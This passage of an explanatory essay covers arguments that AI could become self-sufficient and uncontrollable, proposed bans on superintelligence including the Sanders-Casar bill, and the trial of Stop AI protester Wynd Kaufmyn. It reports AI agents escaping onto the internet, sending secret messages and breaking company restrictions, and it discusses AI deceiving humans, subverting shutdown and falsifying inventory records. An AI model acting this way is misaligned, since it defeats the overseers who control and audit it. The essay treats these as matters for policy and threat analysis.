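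Boudry accepts this but does not think it would end the world. Computer viruses have been in an arms race with security software for decades without causing a catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Escaped AI might also be poorly adapted to independence. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication can limit organisms' ability to thrive in the wild, though many do escape successfully. An AI that needs racks of specialised chips also has few places where it can run undetected.

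Parasites sometimes destroy a host species, usually when they can live on something else. A fungus that infects the skin of amphibians has driven about 90 species extinct, partly because it survives on other species that tolerate it better. An AI program that runs only on computers people maintain has no alternative host if those people die. Machines that could maintain the computers without people would provide one.

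### Losing influence while the machines still need people

People can fail to use the power that this dependence gives them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a hostile machine. Institutions that no longer needed people's work, spending or consent would have less reason to respond to them. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an existential risk even if nobody dies at first, because people might never regain control of their future.

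Their argument matters for selection because people might stop doing the selecting. When customers found out that agent A was lying, they corrected the problem by switching to B. Suppose instead that purchasing software makes nine-tenths of the decisions and keeps copying A 1.2 times as often as B, while the people who make the other tenth refuse to copy A at all. A still spreads 1.08 times as fast as B and makes up about 72% of the total after a year. Technicians would still repair the servers, but their work would no longer give people much say in which AI ran on them.

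Hendrycks and Kulveit's group describe a similar process, but Hendrycks is concerned with what kind of AI succeeds, while Kulveit's group is concerned with what happens to institutions that no longer need people. Even honest and obedient AIs could cause the problem Kulveit's group describes if they did exactly what competing companies and governments asked.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technological progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption may be wrong, because workers who lose their income buy less, and many of them vote. A depression or a political revolt could halt the construction of data centres long before people became irrelevant. But governments that feared falling behind a rival might subsidise the construction anyway. Kulveit and colleagues do not regard the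 outcome as inevitable, but they think preventing it would take substantial research, regulation and international coordination.

### When maintained AI becomes self-sufficient

*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (2022) argues that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate themselves completely without human help. A program that copies itself onto somebody else's server has not replicated itself completely, because it has not copied the server.

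Epidemiologists use a reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, to tell whether a disease will spread. A similar number, *R*, could measure how close machinery is to self-sufficiency. It would be the average number of replacements the machines built for each one that wore out if everyone stopped working. The replacements would have to include the mines, power stations and chip factories, as well as the robots that repair them. After 50 rounds of replacement, about 0.5% of the machines would be left if *R* were 0.9, and there would be 64% more than at the start if *R* were 1.01.

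Automation can therefore proceed gradually for decades while self-sufficiency arrives suddenly. Machines that can do 999 of 1,000 essential steps still cannot sustain themselves. If only people can make the light-sensitive coating that chip factories use to print circuits, *R* falls to zero once the stocks of coating and spare chips run out. Automating that one step could raise *R* above 1, even if little else in the economy had changed.

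Ordinary competition would push industry most of the way toward running without people. A mine that needs 50 technicians has lower costs than one that needs 500, so investors will build more of the cheaper kind. Each owner keeps the savings, but everyone shares the loss of a human workforce that could refuse to cooperate. Like the shared pollutant, that loss puts no single owner at a disadvantage. By choosing the cheapest machines, people could breed machines that no longer need them. This is the most plausible link between the selection Hendrycks describes and the selection Ellen fears, because people's deaths would no longer harm machines that could run without them.

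Cost savings alone might not lead industry to automate fully. Going from 500 workers to 50 saves 450 salaries, while replacing the last ten saves only ten, and their jobs are probably the hardest to automate. Owners would need another motive. An army might want factories that could keep running through a war or a pandemic, and a company might want production that no strike could stop.

Regulators would also need a way to tell how close industry had come to self-sufficient AI. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, similarly argue that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios will be hard to use in law until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing whether AI systems have become able to evolve. An assessment of self-sufficiency would also have to cover physical production.

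To judge whether an automated industrial zone could sustain itself, inspectors could list every essential step that people still perform and check whether any machine could take it over. The zone would become self-sufficient once its machines could do every step on the list. This would tell inspectors more than locking everyone out for a month to see whether the zone kept running. A month's trial would reveal only a dependence on parts that wear out or run out within a month, and chips can last for ten years or more.

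## Proposed bans on superintelligence, and whether they are permanent

The best-known proposals to ban advanced AI define it by how well it thinks rather than by whether it can mine quartz, make chips and repair itself. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) is a single sentence that tens of thousands of people have signed. Scher and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a treaty that governments could adopt. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their bill is the only one of the three proposals that includes a ban meant to be permanent.

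| | 2025 statement | Draft agreement | Sanders and Casar's bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it would prohibit | Developing superintelligence | Large training runs, and research leading towards superintelligence | Superintelligence, and any system with a "precursor" trait |
| Where it draws the line | AI that far outperforms all people at essentially all cognitive tasks | A limit on the computation used in training | AI that exceeds people in most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity |
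| Enforcement | None proposed | Governments track AI chips and check how owners use them | A new federal department, with prison terms of up to 20 years |
| When it would end | Not before scientists agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | When developers can build superintelligence safely | No stated end for the ban, but a separate pause ends once the department has staff and rules |

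### A condition that almost anyone can sign

The Future of Life Institute released the statement on 22 October 2025. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives two conditions for lifting the ban: scientists must broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and the public must strongly support building it. Bengio signed the statement, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for research behind today's AI.

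Accounts differ on what the signatories were asking for. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) described their demand as a suspension. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, which counted more than 50,000 signatures, called it a moratorium. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, insisted that it was a global ban, not a temporary pause.

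All of them can cite the wording. The ban is "not lifted before" the conditions hold, which sets a minimum without committing anyone to lifting it afterwards. Someone who accepts Landry and Ellen's argument could sign believing that scientists would never agree that superintelligence is safe, or would agree only by mistake. Someone who expects a solution within five years could also sign. This helps to explain why the statement attracted such a broad coalition, but it postpones the disagreement until a laboratory announces a solution. The statement also does not name anyone to decide whether scientists have reached a consensus.

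The institute's polling has the same ambiguity. According to SiliconANGLE, 64% of 2,000 American adults thought either that work on superhuman AI should stop until somebody proves it safe or that governments should ban it outright. The figure combines the two groups, so it does not show how many people want a permanent ban.

It is hard to see what evidence could meet the condition for a self-sufficient AI. Ellen's standard of safety covers hundreds of years. To be 95% confident from the operating record alone that the yearly risk of catastrophe is below 0.1%, scientists would need about 3,000 years of operation without a catastrophe. They could get this by running 300 systems for ten years each, but ten-year trials cannot reveal a danger that takes two centuries to build up. Each trial would also mean running a self-sufficient AI, which the ban is supposed to prevent. The consensus would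 have to come from theory, and if the impossibility argument is right, any theory that concluded such an AI was safe would contain an error.

### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote their agreement as one way to implement such a prohibition. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that restricted AI training and research. No one could train a model using more than 10²⁴ operations, and governments would monitor any chip cluster more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s.

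The two limits complement each other. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A company with 100,000 of them could reach that total in seven hours. Inspectors can therefore ignore very small clusters and concentrate on large ones.

The word "premature" in the agreement's title implies that creating superintelligence could later become acceptable. A ban that could end suits the dangers Scher and colleagues have in mind, which include AI with the wrong goals, misuse and war between states. Researchers might solve the problem of wrong goals, and governments might reduce the chance of war. But neither of these advances would stop selection among the parts of a self-sufficient AI.

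The agreement could still delay self-sufficient AI while it lasted, because governments that track AI chips would want to know about any factory making them. But a set of small models, each trained with less than 10²⁴ operations, might one day be able to run mines, power stations and a factory that makes older kinds of chips. Limits on training would not forbid this, even if the machinery no longer needed people.

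### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in the draft agreement. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) adds that they would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system publicly.

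The pause would therefore end when the government is ready, even if no one has shown that advanced AI is safe. A department could hire staff and write rules within two years while the problem of control remained unsolved. Protection would then depend on the department's decisions about individual systems.

Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence became narrower during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the planned bill, first included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. By 23 September, the system had to exceed human performance across most domains, according to a press release reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. An AI that equals people in 60 domains out of 100 and beats them in the other 40 would probably have met the earlier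 definition, but it would not meet the later one.

A system would also count as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This criterion comes closer to what Landry and Ellen fear but still may not cover it. In their account, nobody plans the extinction, and the machinery causes it through side effects it does not detect. A court might decide that such machinery could destroy humanity but could not plan to do so.

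The ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" reaches much further. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), explains that the bill applies this term to any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. Five of the six are the capacity to:

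- automate AI research and development, or greatly accelerate it
- hack into computers
- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement of the bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, also names the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which may be the sixth item on the list. None of these abilities is self-maintenance or self-replication. Even if the list did mention self-replication, a court might take it to mean a program that copies itself to another server, which people would still have to make.

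The trait closest to Ellen's concern is a system's ability to modify its own functions, because the machinery in his argument keeps changing its own configuration. But that trait also covers a coding agent that edits its own instructions and depends on people for every chip. It would not cover an automated industry whose owners had prevented its software from changing, although Ellen's argument might not apply to that industry either.

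### Who could lift a permanent ban?

In their summaries, Sanders and Casar give no expiry date for the ban on superintelligence and no condition that would lift it. The new department could end the pause by writing rules, but it could not end the ban that way. Because one Congress cannot prevent a later one from repealing an ordinary law, a "permanent" ban legally lasts only until Congress repeals it.

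Sanders had already sponsored a bill that stated this explicitly. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes its provision that construction could resume only after Congress passed a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium". Such a clause prevents a ban from ending by accident, for instance because a later law on AI seems to replace it, but does not make the ban harder to repeal deliberately.

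The main legal difference between a conditional ban and a permanent one is who can end it, and how publicly. Officials might end a conditional ban by deciding that its condition has been met, based on technical evidence that few voters ever see. A permanent ban ends only if elected politicians vote to repeal it. Requiring a vote protects the ban from a laboratory with a persuasive but mistaken proof of safety, but not from a change in public opinion. The Eighteenth Amendment, which prohibited alcohol in the United States, had no end date and was much harder to repeal than an ordinary law, yet it was in force for less than 14 years.

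The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, written before the bill's text came out, opposes the bill because the ban would be permanent and the United States would impose it alone. He wants an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for a number of years, until people have better ideas about regulation and alignment. Sanders and Casar respond to the worry about acting alone by making export controls and international agreements against superintelligence an aim of American foreign policy, but the bill does not make the American ban wait for such agreements.

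The bill has not become law. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) gave it little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Would the bill ban AI that already exists?

Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would cover today's models. In their press release, Sanders and Casar wrote that these models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and their bill forbids both abilities. Lawyers could argue over whether AI "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill also forbids the capacity to automate research, without that qualifier.

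This reading of the bill seems right. The bill might also cover more than the leading laboratories' models. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals took a model designed to find safe drugs and reversed its objective to search for toxic molecules. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 of them, including the nerve agent VX. A prosecutor could argue that this model had the capacity to help design chemical weapons, although it was built to find medicines.

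The sponsors had partly addressed the objection when they introduced the bill in September. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems, and said he was excited about medical breakthroughs. But Schlangen's complaint is about the most capable models now in use. Casar also said that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI developing new AI in place of humans. The new department would supervise the removal of such capabilities from existing systems. Sanders and Casar therefore seem to accept that some current models would have to change. Schlangen's objection is a reason to oppose the bill only for people who think those models should remain legal as they are.

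Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Under American law, people are usually reckless if they know of a serious risk and ignore it. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so an engineer might suspect that a new model will learn to hack, even if no one wants it to. The engineer could face up to 20 years in prison, and would need to know how much suspicion counts as recklessness. But if the law punished only intentional violations, a company could train a dangerous model and escape punishment by saying it had hoped for a different result.

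### Casar's narrower ban

In November, Casar gave priority to a smaller measure on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. Early that month, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The next day, Casar posted "Ban RSI". In an interview released on 11 November, he called a "skinny bill" on RSI an important priority for the new Congress and thought it might win some Republican votes.

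This ban would be conditional, unlike the ban on superintelligence. Casar said the process could not continue unabated "until we have better control on the situation", which assumes better control is possible.

The measure would also need to define "recursive self-improvement." The phrase appears only once in the September bill, according to Reason, and the bill does not define it. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes it as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. A company could avoid the ban under that definition by having one employee approve each new version. But if any use of AI in AI research counted, the ban would cover an engineer who asked a chatbot to find a bug.

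Recursive self-improvement and self-sufficiency can also occur separately. An AI might redesign itself every week while people still made all its chips, and an automated industry might maintain itself for decades without inventing a better AI. Banning recursive self-improvement would probably delay self-sufficient AI, because faster AI research would also speed up robotics. But the ban would not stop companies from automating mines and factories with the AI they already had.

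### Why the sponsors want the ban

Sanders and Casar cite recent failures to control AI as reasons for their bill. Their strongest example is an incident at OpenAI, made public in July 2026, in which over 1,000 AI agents found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders's office also presents the bill as a way to hold companies to their promises. Anthropic, for example, committed in 2023 to pause if its technology outpaced its safeguards.

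The incident is good evidence that OpenAI's oversight was poor, but better monitoring might have caught the agents within an hour. Anthropic's promise was conditional, so it supports a pause better than a permanent ban. Landry and Ellen would want self-sufficient AI to remain illegal even if no such incident had happened and every company had kept its word.

Some of the bill's supporters reject the impossibility argument. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill while saying that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path and called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future". People can hold these views and still vote for a permanent ban, perhaps because it is the strongest measure available. Their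 support shows that they consider the risk too high at present, which is a much weaker claim than Landry and Ellen's.

### What a law on self-sufficient AI would have to define

A legislature that accepted the impossibility argument would need a different law, one aimed at self-sufficiency. The three proposals would all forbid a superintelligence that depended on people for every spare part, but might permit a less intelligent automated industry that could run without people. A law aimed at self-sufficiency would forbid that industry but might permit the superintelligence. It would therefore have to supplement laws on superintelligence, because a highly capable AI could be dangerous long before it could maintain itself.

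The law would first have to identify the machinery it covers. Suppose one company owns automated mines, another owns power stations and a third makes chips and robots. Each depends on the other two, so none is self-sufficient, but together they might be. A law that applied its test to each company separately would not cover them. The companies might also be in different countries, with the mines in Chile and the chip factory in Taiwan. No national regulator could inspect the whole group, so the law would eventually need a treaty to support it.

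A law would also have to cover what the machinery could do, not only what it does. The sponsors' summary of 3 September is a useful model because it included systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. A law might forbid any group of machines that could, after a year of modification, maintain its numbers for 50 years without human work. The legislature would have to choose both periods. If it chose 50 days instead of 50 years, the law would also forbid ordinary satellites and wind farms.

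To leave a margin for error, the law could reserve several essential steps for people. If owners had a 5% chance each year of secretly automating a reserved step, a single step would have a 40% chance of being automated within ten years. With three steps, the chance of all of them being automated would be about 6%, provided that each was equally difficult and automating one did not help with the others. In practice, automating one might help with the others, because a robot good enough to assemble one delicate part could probably assemble another, so the law would have to reserve very different kinds of work, such as chemistry, precision optics and mining.

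Inspectors could then borrow a method from nuclear safeguards, which compares the material entering and leaving a plant with the material inside it and investigates any difference. Suppose an industrial zone runs 100,000 chips and a tenth of them wear out each year, so it needs 10,000 replacements. If it buys only 6,000 from factories that people run and still has 100,000 working chips at the end of the year, 4,000 are unaccounted for. The zone may have drawn on a stockpile, or its chips may be lasting longer than the inspectors thought, but inspectors could check both explanations. They would have to count the chips themselves, because an AI that managed the zone's records could falsify them.

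The method is much less useful against machinery that has not yet made anything. Engineers could design an automated chip factory, and train the AI to run it, without using up any parts. The legislature would have to decide whether to ban that work too. A ban would give inspectors more time to act, but they would have to judge what researchers intended to build. The law would also start to cover software and research that also have harmless uses, as Sanders and Casar's list of precursors does.

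## The blockade of OpenAI and the trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Stop AI, a small protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on advanced AI. In February 2025 its members chained shut the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters. One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher, went to jail for it in August 2026. At trial she pleaded *necessity*, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. The impossibility argument is poorly suited to that defence because the predicted harm may be centuries away.

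### From a pause to a permanent ban

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 after leaving PauseAI, which requires its volunteers to obey the law. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American organisation, said in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to use civil disobedience. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that Reichstadter had already used civil disobedience in 2022, when he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

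The founders also wanted more than a pause. Stop AI's proposal demands that governments destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and never allow new ones. Governments would first forbid neural networks trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the level at which Sanders and Casar's pause would begin. The limit would then fall to 10¹² operations, to stop developers from getting around it with more efficient algorithms. A single H100 chip performs that many useful operations in about 2.5 milliseconds, so the lower limit would rule out almost every modern neural network, including bounded systems that could never maintain themselves.

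The proposal also calls for a federal agency whose members must believe that controlling AGI is impossible. Such regulators would be unlikely to accept a mistaken proof of safety, but they would probably reject a correct one too.

### Ellen's case for the blockade

Ellen was one of the group's early organisers. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, he explained the group's plan for a sit-in at OpenAI's gate on 21 October 2024. Kirchner and Reichstadter would block the gate, return after each arrest until a court kept them in custody, and then plead necessity. Ellen hoped that an acquittal would leave them free to go on blocking the entrances. That hope was optimistic, because one jury's acquittal does not bind the next.

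Ellen's post commented on a press release by a colleague, who wrote that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly blocking offices and data centres. Ellen thought a small group could be a nuisance to OpenAI and attract public attention, but that stopping AI would take many communities working together to restrict its data, labour, uses and hardware. He also rejected the suggestion that AGI might arrive within a year, arguing that AI would first have to learn to cope with a world much messier than a game board.

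The press release put the chance that AGI would cause human extinction above 99%. Ellen defended the figure, but only as a long-term risk. His precautionary argument was that nobody can show in advance that an AGI would stay safe. He also needed substrate-needs convergence to conclude that it would kill everyone. One reader who respected the protest asked Stop AI not to tie itself to the 99% claim, because even natural supporters in PauseAI would have to say they disagreed with it.

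Another reader asked why failures should build up, when chip factories run for years without killing everyone inside. Ellen answered that a chip factory depends on its workers and on much of the wider economy, a restraint that a self-sufficient AI would lack. By this account, the process Ellen fears would begin only once machines could do without people, and OpenAI's models were far from that point. He therefore based the planned legal defence on harm he thought OpenAI was already doing, such as taking people's writing and images to train models that generate disinformation.

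### How far the group relies on impossibility

Stop AI's members have mostly argued that nobody can prove AGI safe, which is weaker than Landry and Ellen's claim that control is impossible. Kirchner made the weaker argument at the February 2025 blockade, in an interview for KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. Kaufmyn wants a permanent global ban for a similar reason. According to IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ*, she argues that nobody could guarantee superintelligence would be safe before building it.

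The group's proposal justifies a permanent ban from this weaker claim by requiring evidence that AGI will stay safe *forever*. No experiment could provide that evidence, but no experiment can show that a bridge will stand forever either. People still cross bridges because a collapse would kill a limited number of them, so the proposal also depends on the claim that a failure of AGI could kill everyone.

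More recently the group has relied on the general risk of extinction. Its Bluesky profile defends a permanent ban on the grounds that experts and the heads of AI companies admit superintelligence *could* end all human life. Many people who think control is difficult but not impossible would agree. Matthew Hall, whom members elected as leader in autumn 2025, worried that people who get too frightened shut down. Kaufmyn told Morgan that the group now also talks about autonomous weapons, surveillance and job losses, and that for her the campaign is really about corporations running the world.

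Someone could therefore join a Stop AI protest without having heard of substrate-needs convergence. Ellen, who became an adviser to the group, publicly asked activists to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027.

### From the chained doors to jail

On Saturday, 22 February 2025, OpenAI's offices were closed. KQED's reporter watched Reichstadter claim a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat, then chain and lock the front doors by their handles with a steel chain. He, Kaufmyn and others then sat down in front of them. OpenAI called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away. The protesters refused to move, and the police cited them and cut the chain.

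Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. She and her co-defendants, Kirchner and Reichstadter, admitted blocking the doors. They wanted a trial so that a jury would hear about the risk of extinction. In November 2025 a member of their defence team handed a subpoena to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on stage at a public event. A judge cancelled the subpoena the following month, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

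Kaufmyn's trial began in June 2026. Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, testified in her defence about how hard it is to guarantee the safety of future AI systems. His testimony was useful evidence that the danger is serious, but he does not share Landry and Ellen's view. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and so defer to them, which assumes that a better design could solve the problem.

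The jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts. NDTV reported that David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who supports her, said the jury had rejected the necessity defence. Jurors do not have to give reasons, so the verdict does not show which part of the defence failed. Judge Michael Begert later dismissed the business-interference count because of First Amendment problems, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Kaufmyn had faced up to a year in jail. She was sentenced to 14 days, fines she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and an order to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

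News reports of the outcome differ mainly because they describe different stages of the case. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* correctly lists four convictions, but only three remained after the judge's decision. Reports of a seven-day sentence give the time Kaufmyn had to serve from 14 August, since each day in jail counted as two. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) says she is believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. That can be true only if it means jailed after a conviction, because Reichstadter had already spent time in the county jail in December 2025, accused of violating an order to stay away from OpenAI.

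Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to challenge the stay-away order. No news outlet seems to have reported an appeal against the convictions by December 2026. California allows 30 days to appeal after a misdemeanour sentence, so the deadline passed in July.

### Testing the argument against the law

The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), the state's standard instruction to juries, lists six things the defendant must prove.

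| What the defendant must prove | How the impossibility argument bears on it |
| --- | --- |
| She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil | Extinction is certainly serious enough, but the argument puts it far in the future |
| She had no adequate legal alternative | A distant danger leaves time for lawful ones |
| She did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided | Easy to meet if the blockade really helped to avoid extinction |
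| She actually believed the act was necessary | Depends on her sincerity, not on whether the argument is right |
| A reasonable person would have believed it too | Difficult while the argument has no proof that other researchers can check |
| She did not substantially contribute to the emergency | Easy to meet, since the protesters were not building AI |

Kaufmyn had to show that a reasonable person would have thought the blockade necessary, not that AI will kill everyone. Russell's testimony could help her, but someone can reasonably believe in the danger without believing that chaining a door would prevent it.

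Imminence is the biggest obstacle to a necessity defence. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3402. Duress or Threats* explains that under necessity the threatened harm lies in the "immediate future". In *People v. Weber*, a case from the 1980s, a California court refused the defence to people who had protested against nuclear weapons. The judges required an immediate, imminent fear rather than a potential danger, and warned that otherwise people might rob banks because of unemployment. Landry's threat is less imminent than theirs, since Landry expects extinction to take up to 500 years and a nuclear war could have begun on the afternoon of the protest.

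Kaufmyn told reporters there was a credible risk of extinction within one to three years. Her claim fits the law better, but it relies on general extinction risk and on the short timelines that Ellen rejects.

Her supporters could argue that the emergency is the last chance to act, which may come long before the deaths. A signalman must stop a train heading for a broken bridge while it still has room to brake, even if the bridge is miles away. In Landry and Ellen's argument, the chance to act ends when the machines can sustain themselves. Even if Cotra is right that this will probably happen within ten years, ten years is a long time for an emergency.

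Climate activists face the same difficulty. Legal Planet's *Asserting "Climate Necessity" in Defense of Civil Disobedience* (2020) calls the standard tough but not impossible for them to meet, because scientists have shown that the dangers of climate change are already severe and accelerating. Climate activists can cite measured warming, but nobody has measured machines drifting toward conditions that people cannot survive.

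Planning a protest in advance makes it look even less like an emergency. On 30 April 2026, weeks before Kaufmyn's trial, a California appeal court rejected the necessity defense of Wayne Hsiung, an animal rights activist convicted of trespass. It did so because of the activists' extensive planning, according to Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*. Four months before they chained OpenAI's doors, Stop AI's members had announced that they intended to block the company and plead necessity.

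The same ruling might have helped Kaufmyn in another way. Presiding Justice Jackson reversed Hsiung's conviction for trespass with intent to interfere with a business, because jurors should have heard evidence that he misunderstood the law, but left in place his conviction for refusing to leave. Kaufmyn faced a similar charge involving intent, but this argument depends on what a defendant believed about the law, not on whether AI can be controlled. California's attorney general thinks the court confused mistakes of law with necessity, according to Daily Journal's *Can you trespass to save a chicken*.

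Kaufmyn also had to show that she had no adequate legal alternative. Under the usual test, as stated in *P. v. Pettway CA3*, a defendant can argue that there was no time to go to the authorities or that going to them would have been futile. The judges in *Weber* thought the possibility of lawful protest was enough to defeat the defence, and Kaufmyn could have protested lawfully by moving a few feet. She might reply that nobody listens to people on a sidewalk. But other opponents of advanced AI have since tried legislation and civil litigation, the latter reported in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026). Neither has stopped the companies so far, though that does not make either futile.

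The impossibility argument makes this part of the defence harder. Only governments could enforce a permanent ban, so turning to them would be the only plan that could work.

The blockade also probably could not have averted the harm. It closed one entrance to an office that was already shut for the weekend, and the police removed the chain. Even if it had stopped OpenAI and every competitor for a whole day, an extinction due in 500 years would come only one day later, assuming the impossibility argument is right and nothing else changed.

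Activists can answer that a blockade works indirectly, by persuading the public to demand a ban. That describes Stop AI's aim much better, but a ban would then depend on the later choices of millions of voters and politicians. A defendant would struggle to show that breaking the law was necessary to start that process.

### The prosecutor and the supporters

Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, said the jury had rejected "the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". She did not say in her statement what the danger was. A chained door could trap people during a fire, but the risk was presumably small in a closed office with protesters and police outside.

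A stronger argument for the prosecution is that the law has to treat other sincere protesters the same way. In *People v. Garziano*, Abbe (1991) ruled that people who had broken the law while demonstrating at an abortion clinic could not plead necessity. Many opponents of abortion believe as firmly as Kaufmyn does that they are saving lives, so if sincere belief were enough, the defence would protect them too.

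Krueger suggested Kaufmyn could become known as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". Both women accepted arrest for a cause, but Parks broke the segregation rule she wanted to end, whereas Kaufmyn has no objection to laws against trespassing. Russell said Kaufmyn "stood up for her beliefs and is being punished". People can admire her for that and still think the verdict was right. Kaufmyn said before the trial she was willing to accept the consequences.

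### A break over non-violence

By the time of the trial, Stop AI had parted with both its founders. Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, though he still appeared at the group's events. In November, Kirchner allegedly assaulted Hall during an argument in which he suggested abandoning non-violence, according to Goldman. The group expelled Kirchner and announced that it feared he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees.

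OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices on 21 November after threats that the authorities believed came from Kirchner, KQED reported. He did not appear in court that day, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Members of Stop AI said in June 2026 that they had not seen him since he disappeared, and Kaufmyn publicly asked him to get in touch. Stop AI's current leaders say they are deeply committed to non-violence.

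The group has also begun to turn from companies to politicians. Its last public event of 2025 was a vigil at San Francisco City Hall. After her sentencing, Kaufmyn said that legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies" and that she hoped to win over the city's supervisors. She is starting with the board's president, Rafael Mandelman, whom she knows from her years at City College. Supervisors cannot enact a national or international ban, but they could pass a resolution supporting one, which might have some influence because OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in the city.

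### Do such protests change anything?

Stop AI's proposal relies on research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who found that non-violent campaigns against governments have very rarely failed once 3.5% of the population took part. In the United States that would be about 12 million people, while Kaufmyn's press conferences drew about 20. Chenoweth was also studying attempts to overthrow governments, which have to succeed only once, whereas a permanent ban would need enough public support to survive every later election.

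The proposal's other example is Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads to demand an end to new oil and gas licences. When the group stopped its protests in 2025, it said the government had met this demand. But the Labour Party had promised to end new licences before it won the 2024 election, and it is hard to tell how much the protests contributed. Index on Censorship notes that the imprisonment of key activists was a major concern at the group's final march.

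Disruptive protest may help more moderate groups. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed people in Britain before and after a week in 2022 when Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway. People who became more aware of the group also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation. PauseAI might benefit from Stop AI in the same way, but it also risks guilt by association. In April 2026, after a man with no formal role in either group allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home, Elmore had to answer reporters' questions about the attack while preparing to lobby Congress.

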